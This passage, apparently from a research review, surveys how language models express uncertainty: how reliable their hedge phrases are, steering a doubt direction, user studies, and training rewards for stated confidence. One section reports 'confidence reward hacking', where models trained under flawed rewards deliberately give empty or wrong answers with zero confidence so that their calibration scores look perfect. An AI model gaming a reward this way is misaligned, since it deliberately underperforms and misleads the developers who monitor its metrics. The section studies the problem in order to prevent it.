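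On other sets, the average error more than doubled. One reason is that a phrase's accuracy tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.76. In the extreme case, a model might be right 90% of the time on an easy set and 50% on a hard one, and its "fairly certain" answers would be right equally often on each. The phrase's accuracy would then reflect only how hard the questions are. The models tested weren't that extreme, but the low consistency of order shows that the ranking of phrases often changed. Answers with one phrase might be more likely to be right than answers with another on medical questions, but less likely on legal ones.

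Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set included a common phrase with accuracy below 10%. This criticism is less convincing because six of the seven sets consist of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, where blind guesses are right 20% to 50% of the time. A well-calibrated model would rarely need a phrase for a 10% chance on such questions.

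Liu and Cohan tested whether hedges track internal confidence in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They calculated the model's average internal confidence for each phrase on one part of a dataset, then measured how far that average was from its internal confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. The pattern is the same as for accuracy, although for some models the error increased only slightly on new questions.

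The order of the phrases was more consistent, with a correlation between datasets of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But much of that consistency came from answers with no hedge, which the researchers count as a phrase category. When they left those answers out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether they hedge at all is a better guide to their accuracy than which hedge they choose.

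Larger models generally used phrases more consistently. In the Qwen3 family, the error across datasets fell from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.13 for the largest. Liu, Zong and colleagues likewise found that more accurate models used phrases more consistently, but they compared only seven models. However, GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano both had an error of 0.26, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ordered its phrases less consistently than Gemini 3 Flash.

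Hedges can be stable across datasets because the confidence behind them differs little from phrase to phrase, so greater stability doesn't make them more informative. If a model's internal confidence were about 0.9 behind every phrase on every dataset, its phrases would be perfectly stable but uninformative. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error across datasets in the study and tied for the narrowest spread between phrases. In the Qwen3 family, the spread relative to the average narrowed from 0.24 in the smallest model to 0.17 in the largest.

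Telling a model in its prompt that it has good access to its own uncertainty had a similar effect. Earlier work had found that this prompt makes hedges more faithful by human standards, but it narrowed the spread of internal confidence between phrases in all four models that Liu and Cohan tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. A model's hedges can therefore seem more appropriate to people while differing less in the internal confidence they reflect.

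### A direction for doubt

Researchers have also looked for the source of hedging in the activations a model computes before it writes an answer. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that they could control how doubtful a model sounds by changing its activations along a single direction.

They started with questions from three sets of short factual questions, drew several answers to each from a model, and had another model score how much doubt each answer expressed. They then selected the questions that produced the most and the least doubtful answers. At each layer of the model, they averaged the activations at the end of the question for both groups and took the difference:

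r = mean activation (doubtful answers) − mean activation (confident answers)

After scaling r to length 1, they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model generated an answer. In all three of the models they first tested, adding it made the wording more doubtful and subtracting it made the wording less doubtful. A direction calculated from one set of questions also worked on the other two sets, so it isn't tied to a particular subject or to a few specific words.

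Ji and colleagues compared the doubt in the wording with the model's uncertainty about meaning. To estimate the latter, they grouped repeated answers to the same question by meaning and calculated the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers with meaning c. The entropy is 0 if every answer names the same city and about 0.69 if the answers split evenly between two cities. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between semantic entropy and doubtful wording was 0.59 on one set, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on the third. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.71.

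The lowest figure probably overstates the mismatch. If a model replies "I don't know" every time, its wording expresses great doubt, but its entropy is zero because all the answers have the same meaning. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42.8% of the questions in the third set, so such cases must have lowered the correlation. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral-7B refused only 15.4% of the same questions and had a correlation of 0.15.

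When a detector flagged an answer as a likely error, the researchers then used the direction to add doubt in proportion to the gap between the model's semantic uncertainty and the uncertainty in its wording. This table shows average results over the three question sets, as percentages of all questions. Before the intervention, almost no wrong answers expressed doubt without refusing outright.

| Model | Confident and wrong, before | Confident and wrong, after | Wrong but doubtful, after | Refusals, before and after | Right, before and after |
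|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1, 27.9 | 48.5, 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8, 21.2 | 45.3, 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2, 22.1 | 35.7, 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1, 10.1 | 64.1, 62.9 |

Confident errors fell in every model, with a small loss of right answers. But in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, most of the reduction came from extra refusals. In the other two, more of it came from wrong answers that now expressed doubt. Random changes to the activations also reduced confident errors. On one set, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of confident errors was 23.3% without any change, 20.1% with a random direction and 19.0% with the doubt direction. The doubt direction's advantage was much clearer on another set, where the rates were 40.2%, 35.2% and 26.2%, respectively.

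Steering shows that these models can express more doubt than they normally do, and that the direction helps produce the wording. It doesn't show that a model normally uses the direction when its answer is likely to be wrong. The researchers found the direction by contrasting doubtful and confident wording, not wrong and right answers. During steering, they used repeated sampling or separate predictors trained on the model's activations to determine when the model should hedge. The method only adds doubt, so it can't remove needless hedges.

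*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested hedging in the small model Qwen3-4B with 450 short stories about objects such as a pencil hidden in one of three coloured boxes. The model should say that the pencil is in the third box if the story rules out the other two, and that it might be there if the story rules out only one of them. In the uncertain stories, Qwen3-4B sounded certain 14% of the time when it answered in words. It gave a definite answer 27% of the time when it could reply "I don't know", and chose 5 80% of the time when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

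The researchers analysed the model with transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found 20 features that were more active in uncertain stories and pushed the model towards words such as "might". When they suppressed these features, correct expressions of uncertainty fell from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 strongest features for certainty had no effect on answers that expressed certainty. The researchers conclude that the model expresses certainty by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides this default.

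Strengthening the 20 uncertainty features made the model hedge in 32 of 34 stories where it had wrongly sounded certain. It also turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", but corrected only 1 of 241 numerical ratings. Interventions that change hedging words therefore don't necessarily change stated confidence.

On a different task, strengthening these features made the model express doubt even where little was warranted. When the model was asked whether someone could start a fire using kindling, its wording changed from "someone can start a fire" to "someone could start a fire". The effect was greater for improbable events, so it still depended on context. But Mazzaccara and colleagues tested one small model without step-by-step reasoning, and their stories contained all the information needed to tell whether a hedge was right. A model may detect that a story leaves two boxes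 open but not that it has misremembered a capital city.

### What poor hedges cost readers

In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, participants earned a point for relying on an assistant's right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. After each of the 50 rounds, they learned whether they had chosen well. They averaged 97% with an assistant that hedged only its wrong answers.

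Two other groups of 25 played with assistants that misused their wording five times in the first 20 rounds, then used it correctly for the remaining 30. The overconfident assistant expressed certainty about wrong answers, and the underconfident one hedged right answers.

| Assistant | Average in the early rounds | Average in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

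Participants recovered fully from the underconfident assistant but not from the overconfident one. All of the overconfident assistant's hedged answers were wrong, but participants still relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in the comparison group. Its misleading expressions of certainty may have made them doubt its wording altogether. However, the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones, which may also have removed people whom the wording confused.

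*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* compared accurate hedges with hedges that a real system could produce. Its 210 participants read recorded conversations in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. Most participants saw the model's message but not the piece it had chosen. They judged whether to accept the move or to intervene, for example by undoing it or asking for an explanation.

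Five groups saw different versions of the same moves. The researchers wrote the hedges themselves because the models they tested produced generic hedges less than 1% of the time. Of the moves, 36.4% were right. The last column uses this figure to combine the two acceptance rates into an approximate share of good decisions, where a good decision is accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one.

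| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% |
| Message with a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |
| Original message and the puzzle board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% |

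The perfectly placed hedges appeared on about half of the wrong moves and cut acceptance of those moves from 59% to 34%. With these hedges, participants decided about as well as the group that could see the board. This is an upper limit rather than a workable method, because placing the hedges required knowing which moves were wrong.

In the more realistic version, the model estimated how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and a hedge was added when its estimates were widely spread. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. Participants' acceptance of hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, which wasn't statistically significant. Their acceptance of errors without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

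The model-based hedges were significantly worse than the perfectly placed ones at helping participants separate right moves from wrong ones, and didn't differ significantly from plain descriptions. Both kinds of hedge made the model sound about equally unsure, so the difference came from where the hedges were placed. The participants judged recordings and got no feedback on their decisions. With feedback, they might have learned to ignore the poor hedges.

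In a separate experiment, Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese, but the extra hedges may not keep Japanese readers from relying too much on its answers, since readers may treat them as ordinary politeness.

### Did models learn weak hedges from graders?

We would expect hedges to track accuracy only weakly if graders rewarded or penalised wording regardless of correctness, but there could be other causes. A model may have copied the habits of the people who wrote its training text, as GPT-4o's hedging in Japanese and Mandarin suggests. It may also lack a good internal signal of which answers are wrong, in which case even a perfect grader couldn't teach it to hedge well. We can't tell these explanations apart by measuring finished models.

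Showing that training makes hedges less informative about accuracy requires comparing models before and after training. Zhou and colleagues came closest. They compared models before and after preference training, but measured how often the models used hedges and strengtheners, not whether the hedges became worse signs of error. Liu and Cohan focused on models that had already gone through preference training and left its effect to future work. Leng and colleagues' control experiment measured a loss of information after training with a biased reward model, but in numerical confidence ratings rather than hedges.

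A better test would save the same model before and after preference training, give both versions the same questions, and compare the accuracy of their hedged and plain answers. AUROC alone wouldn't be enough. Take Model B from the earlier example, which hedged 50 of its 100 answers, and suppose that training changed its wording at random without changing its answers:

| Change to Model B | Accuracy of hedged answers | Accuracy of plain answers | AUROC |
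|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 90% | 0.81 |
| Drops half of its hedges | 30% | 70% | 0.66 |
| Hedges half of its plain answers | 50% | 90% | 0.66 |

The AUROC is the same whether training removes hedges or adds them, but removing them makes plain answers less reliable, and adding them makes hedged answers more reliable. In *Wrong with Confidence*, plain answers were right only about 60% of the time and most errors had no hedge, which looks more like the second row than the third. But a model that seldom hedged and never had a good signal of its errors could produce the same result.

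The test would also need a second copy of the model, trained the same way but with a reward that ignores hedges. If both copies' hedges became less informative, something else in the training would be responsible. If this happened only with the biased reward, that would be good evidence that the graders' preferences had caused it.

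## Rewarding stated confidence according to correctness

If a program can check a model's answers during training, a developer can have the model state its confidence as a number and score that number against the result. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a stated confidence c between 0 and 1, and it earns:

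- 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right
- −c² if the answer is wrong

The reward is the usual one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 30%, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses 0.09.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is:

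p · [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) · c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when c equals p. A model that reports c = p therefore scores p² on average. At p = 0.3 that is 0.09, whereas claiming 90% confidence would score −0.27 on average. The model also can't raise its score by choosing an answer that is more certain to be wrong, because p² rises with p.

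Over many answers, the average reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. In the earlier three-model example, each model got 60 out of 100 questions right. Model B, whose wording separated its right answers from its wrong ones, would earn 0.45 per answer. Model A, which expressed 60% confidence every time, would earn 0.36, and Model C, which hedged at random, would earn 0.27. So blanket hedging is safe under this reward, but a model with any idea which of its answers are wrong could earn more by varying its confidence.

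### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence.

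The table compares this method with training on correctness alone. It also includes a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The last two columns average results over six other question sets that neither model saw in training.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
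| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training that rewarded only correctness, the model's calibration error was the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer and got 63% right. RLCR removed nearly all of that error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

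Much of this improvement came from lowering confidence overall. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that always stated 62% would have scored about 0.24. The rest came from tending to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and the model used a wide range of numbers, with many between 0.4 and 0.8. Still, an AUROC of 0.69 is modest. The average probability of the tokens in the correctness-only model's answers had a slightly higher AUROC on HotpotQA, at 0.72, although those probabilities were badly calibrated and had a lower AUROC than RLCR on the other questions (0.60 against 0.68).

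The reward improved calibration more than the prompt to analyse uncertainty did. When the researchers prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's.

RLCR also worked on OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, though less well, with both reaching an AUROC of only 0.58 on HotpotQA. On mathematics, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but the separate predictor had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

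Calibration on unfamiliar questions remained poor in absolute terms, and the models sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The averages also include some good results that were coincidental. On a set of common-sense questions where every method got about 90% right, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated because it stated 85–100% confidence on every answer.

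### A logarithmic reward for confidence alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a different proper scoring rule. For a stated confidence c, the model receives a reward of ln(c) if its answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. The highest possible reward is zero, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores −4.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers cap the penalty by treating 10 as 99.9% and 0 as 0.1%.

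The bigger difference from RLCR is that the reward applies only to the model's stated confidence. The model writes its answer first, and training then treats that answer as fixed. Accuracy should therefore stay about the same, and the model can't improve its calibration by changing its answers.

Training Llama-3-8B this way on TriviaQA left its accuracy unchanged at 63.1%, cut its calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023, and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Sampling ten answers and measuring their agreement discriminated slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.82. A small predictor trained on the model's activations also had an AUROC of 0.82, though its calibration error of 0.019 was about the same as the trained model's.

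The skill transferred unevenly. On medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions it didn't improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters also distinguished correct from incorrect answers well on TriviaQA after training, but three of the four still had calibration errors between 0.09 and 0.15.

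Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested PPO-M and PPO-C, the two corrections that use graders' preferences instead of correctness. On TriviaQA, these gave calibration errors of 0.326 and 0.361 and AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54, so they did little or nothing to improve the untrained model's confidence. The comparison was uneven, but it suggests that correctness labels help a lot when a developer can get them.

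It's unclear whether training answers and confidence together is better than training confidence alone. Damani and colleagues trained confidence alone on HotpotQA with a Brier penalty, starting from the correctness-only model, and got an AUROC of only 0.53. They suspect that the earlier training had made the model a poor starting point. The strong TriviaQA result shows that training confidence alone can work.

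### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

Rewarding calibration is risky when the same reward also shapes the answers, because a model can always be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that tries to answer correctly and honestly states its probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is negative unless the outcome is certain. If it fails deliberately, it earns 0.

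Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they trained on the Brier penalty alone and let it affect the whole output. The model soon produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy was 0%, but its Brier score and calibration error were both a perfect 0.00, so a developer who watched only the calibration measures would have thought the training had succeeded.

Adding a point for correctness removes the temptation only if the point is large enough. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the Brier penalty, so that a right answer earns 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −2c². This is still a proper scoring rule, and the model still does best by reporting c = p for whatever answer it gives. But an honest attempt now earns:

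p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

An honest attempt earns a negative reward on average whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3, the average is −0.12, so the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

A logarithmic reward with one point added for correctness has the same flaw. When the model's chance of being correct is below about 0.65, its expected reward is higher if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy task where the model saw at most five draws and predicted which of five options would come up next. Under the logarithmic reward, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% under RLCR. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of this behaviour, which the researchers suggested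 many datasets may not provoke.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that some realistic datasets do, and they called the behaviour confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a range of rewards on four datasets, including a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed two source paragraphs at random. The table shows the trained models' accuracy.

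| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| RLCR reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic, plus one point | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

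On the modified HotpotQA, the doubled penalty reduced the model's correct answers by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. We would expect this pattern if the model gave up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of its final answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The losses were much greater under the logarithmic reward, which has a higher threshold.

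The theory doesn't predict everything in the table. The doubled penalty barely affected results on the hard BigMath questions, even though average accuracy there was only 32%, while on DeepMath the model stopped giving right answers altogether. Tan and colleagues leave the reasons to future work. One possible reason is chance during training. As in the experiments with bonuses for surface features, a model can learn a trick only after it happens to try it. Once giving up has raised its reward on some questions, the model may also give up on questions it could have answered.

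"Unknown" with zero confidence is hardly deceptive, and some users would prefer it to a guess with a 10% chance of being right. It may be the best reply to a question whose sources are missing. But the doubled penalty makes the model withhold any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. Under the RLCR reward, the model would give an answer that had a 30% chance of being right and state 30% confidence, and the user could decide whether that was good enough.

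### Conditions for a reward that resists this

Tan and colleagues set out what a reward needs in order to rule out this kind of gaming. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require:

- **Interpretability.** f rises with c, and g falls. More confidence always means more reward for a right answer and less for a wrong one.
- **Proper scoring.** For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c) is highest at c = p and nowhere else.
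- **Best effort.** The expected reward for honest reporting, p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), rises with p, so a better answer always pays more.

A small increase in stated confidence c must raise the model's reward f(c) if it is right and lower its reward g(c) if it is wrong. For a proper scoring rule, these two effects must cancel out on average exactly when c equals p, the probability that the model is right. Tan and colleagues show that this happens when f′(c) = (1 − c)·w(c) and g′(c) = −c·w(c), where w(c) is positive. RLCR is the case w(c) = 2.

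Best effort is easy to check under proper scoring. The slope of the honest reward at p is f(p) − g(p), the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at that confidence. Because f rises and g falls as confidence increases, this difference is smallest near zero confidence. A developer therefore only has to check that, at almost no confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

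RLCR just meets the condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 when c = 0. The doubled penalty fails it because a right answer with zero confidence loses a point, while a wrong one loses nothing. A logarithmic reward can also be made safe by scaling it down relative to the point for correctness. Tan and colleagues tested a version that fails the condition only for confidence below 1 in 203, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

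A reward based only on correctness meets weaker versions of all three conditions, because it gives the model no incentive to misreport its confidence or to answer badly. The strict versions matter because this reward gives the model no incentive to report its confidence honestly either.

Many rewards meet the strict conditions, and they penalise errors differently. RLCR penalises the model equally for being 20 points too confident and 20 points too cautious. Others penalise one of these errors more than the other, and in the experiments they generally shifted the models' average confidence in the expected direction. A developer of a medical system might choose one that penalises overconfidence more.

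Safety in this sense guarantees only that honest effort has the highest expected reward, and training may still fail to produce that behavior. The safe reward with the heaviest penalty for overconfidence cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the hard DeepMath questions to 29.2%, compared with 41.9% under correctness-only training. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to that under correctness-only training, which is fair for most of their results but not for this one.

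### Why the absolute difference fails

It may seem simpler to penalise the plain distance between confidence and outcome, without squaring it. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, sketches such a penalty in a supplement, without training a model on it:

penalty = |c − y|

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In Sahoo's version, c is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option in a multiple-choice question, but the same problem would arise with stated confidence.

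For any single answer, the penalty is smallest when c matches the outcome, as Sahoo notes. But the model has to state c before the outcome is known. The average penalty is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, which is linear in c, so it is always lowest at one end of the range. The model minimizes it by claiming 100% if p is above 0.5 and 0% if p is below 0.5.

The table shows the average cost of different reports when the true probability is 0.7.

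| Reported confidence | Absolute difference | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | unlimited |

If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the absolute difference between stated confidence and correctness gives an expected penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for falsely claiming certainty. Sahoo proposed this penalty to discourage inflated confidence, but it would encourage inflated confidence on every answer that is more likely right than wrong.

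The problem comes from comparing confidence with a single outcome. If the model answered the same question ten times and got seven right, a penalty on the distance between c and 0.7 would be lowest when c is 0.7. Tan and colleagues mention a published method that compares confidence with a smoothed measure of accuracy in roughly this way. That method isn't a proper scoring rule either, but it should give the model less incentive to exaggerate.

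### From risk thresholds to a scoring rule

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same squared penalty as RLCR by considering how users would act on a model's confidence. This gives a reason to choose that penalty over other proper scoring rules.

One approach starts with a test in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), where t is a risk threshold between 0 and 1. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 3 points at t = 0.75. Answering has a positive expected score only if the model's chance of being right is greater than t. Scoring on accuracy alone is the case t = 0, which makes any guess worthwhile.

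Wu and colleagues tried to train for this by putting a random threshold t in each prompt and scoring the answer accordingly. It didn't work for Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. The model refused about as often whatever the threshold, and it refused too much even at t = 0, when wrong answers carried no penalty.

They then took the decision out of the model's hands. The model always answers and states its confidence c, and a program shows the answer if c is at least t and withholds it otherwise. After the researchers rescale the scores to keep penalties from growing without limit, a right answer earns 1 if shown, a wrong one earns −1 if shown, and a withheld answer earns 2t − 1. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each, gives:

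Right: c + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from c to 1 = 1 − (1 − c)²

Wrong: −c + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from c to 1 = −c²

This is exactly the RLCR reward. The derivation also explains why large exaggerations are penalized disproportionately. If a model claims 90% confidence when its true chance of being correct is 30%, its answer is shown to every user whose threshold lies between 30% and 90%, and all of them would have been better off without it. The harm to each of these users increases with their threshold, so the total loss grows with the square of the exaggeration.

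Giving some thresholds more weight than others produces a different reward. Wu and colleagues put most of the weight near 0 and 1, to reflect users who want every guess and users who want near-certainty, and got a scaled and capped version of the logarithmic reward. Tan and colleagues prove that any weighting of the thresholds gives a reward that meets at least the weak versions of their conditions. They also prove that every such reward comes from some weighting, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers. A developer can therefore choose a reward based on how much risk users will accept.

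A reward with a single fixed threshold teaches a model less than RLCR does. Damani and colleagues trained a model that earned 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This reward trains the model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above 50%. When they later asked it for numerical confidence, its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.61 and its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.69 and 0.03 for RLCR.

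With the equal-weight reward, Qwen3-4B solved 39.5% of the problems on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training. Its AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90, well above GPT-5's 0.71. A smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.56 to 0.18, close to GPT-5's 0.16. GPT-5 solved far more of the problems (68.0%) and had no special training for this task, so the comparison mainly shows that a small model can learn to recognise its own wrong answers in a field it has trained on.

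The model also became better calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, despite training only on mathematics. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues describe this as on par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their figures support only the comparison with Gemini, which had an error of 0.45, while Grok-4's was 0.31. An error of 0.46 is also large. The model got 5.8% of the questions right, so if it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 50%. Its AUROC of 0.70 is better evidence that something useful carried over from the mathematics training.

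Wu and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that also trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the score an answer will get. They tested this prediction as a measure of confidence, which required no special reward. On BeyondAIME, the critic's prediction was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an error of 0.06. On SimpleQA it was worse, at 0.67. A developer who only needs to filter answers on familiar tasks could use the critic instead of training the model's stated confidence.

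### Confidence in individual claims

A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't show a reader which part is doubtful. In another version of their method, Wu and colleagues had the model state its confidence in each step of its solution and briefly explain any doubt. The program could check only the final answer, so the researchers had to combine the step scores into one before scoring the model's confidence.

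Multiplying the confidences for each step lets the model look calibrated without being so. If a wrong solution has ten steps and the model gives each one 80% confidence, the product is about 11%. That is a sensible confidence for the whole solution, but no single step is marked as doubtful. Using the lowest confidence instead forces the model to give at least one step 11% to get the same result, and it gains most by choosing a step where an error would make the solution wrong.

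GPT-5 then labeled each step in the BeyondAIME solutions as right or wrong. The AUROC for separating right steps from wrong ones was 0.62 before training, 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the lowest number. Calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.31 and 0.26, respectively. Checking the final answer can therefore teach a model something about which steps to doubt, although calibration error remained large and the step labels came from another model.

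### Checkable answers and unscored words

All of these rewards require a way to judge whether an answer is right. The experiments used questions with short answers that a program could compare with a known solution. Even then, the comparison can be wrong. Damani and colleagues restricted their mathematics problems to ones with numerical answers because errors in checking could destabilise training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a trivia answer as right if enough of its words overlapped with the reference answer.

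A model trained with an unreliable checker learns to predict the checker's verdicts. If the checker misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 95% chance of being right is 86%. Random errors only narrow the range of stated confidence. Systematic errors are worse, because the model would learn to state high confidence in whatever mistakes the checker tends to accept.

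Sahoo points out that correctness labels are usually unavailable for open-ended writing, and suggests using agreement between repeated answers instead. That would reward the model for faithfully reporting its internal confidence, even in mistakes it makes consistently. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that an AI judge or a reward model could supply the labels. The stated confidence would then estimate the chance that the judge approves, which brings back the judge's biases unless the developer hides the wording from it.

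These rewards also score only the stated number. In RLCR, the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty between its answer and its confidence, but the program checks correctness and computes the Brier penalty without reading that analysis. After training on mathematics, the confidence scores had improved, but the analyses were still generic and often didn't refer to particular steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues got more specific analyses by first training the model on 500 examples written by a stronger model. With this extra training, however, accuracy on subjects other than mathematics fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, mostly because the model kept putting stray numbers where its answer should go.

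A model could write "the answer is certainly Nouadhibou", state a confidence of 0.2 in the next field and lose almost no reward. The number would warn a reader who sees it, but many chatbots show only the text. The experiments on Qwen3-4B's internal features suggested that a change that makes a model hedge in words can leave its stated numbers almost unchanged, so there is little reason to assume that improving the numbers will by itself improve the hedges.

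## Training models to choose words that match their confidence

A developer can get somewhat better hedges by asking for them. Tao and colleagues told models to hedge when uncertain and tested them on SimpleQA. The AUROC of the wording rose from 0.51 to 0.70 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.47 to 0.56 for gpt-oss-120b. Some of the gain may come from refusals, which count as zero confidence. The calibration error of gpt-oss-120b stayed very high, at 0.63.

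Training can change a model's wording more thoroughly, but the developer first has to decide whether the words should match how often the model's answers agree with each other, how often similar answers turn out to be right, or what a reader should conclude. This choice determines which mistakes the model will still state confidently.

### Teaching a model with its own hedged answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tunes a model on its own answers with hedges added. The researchers used 5,654 trivia questions and prepared the training answers in five steps:

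1. Draw ten answers to each question from the model.
2. Split each answer into assertions. (Nearly all contained only one, so the researchers skipped this step in practice.)
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each assertion as the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it.
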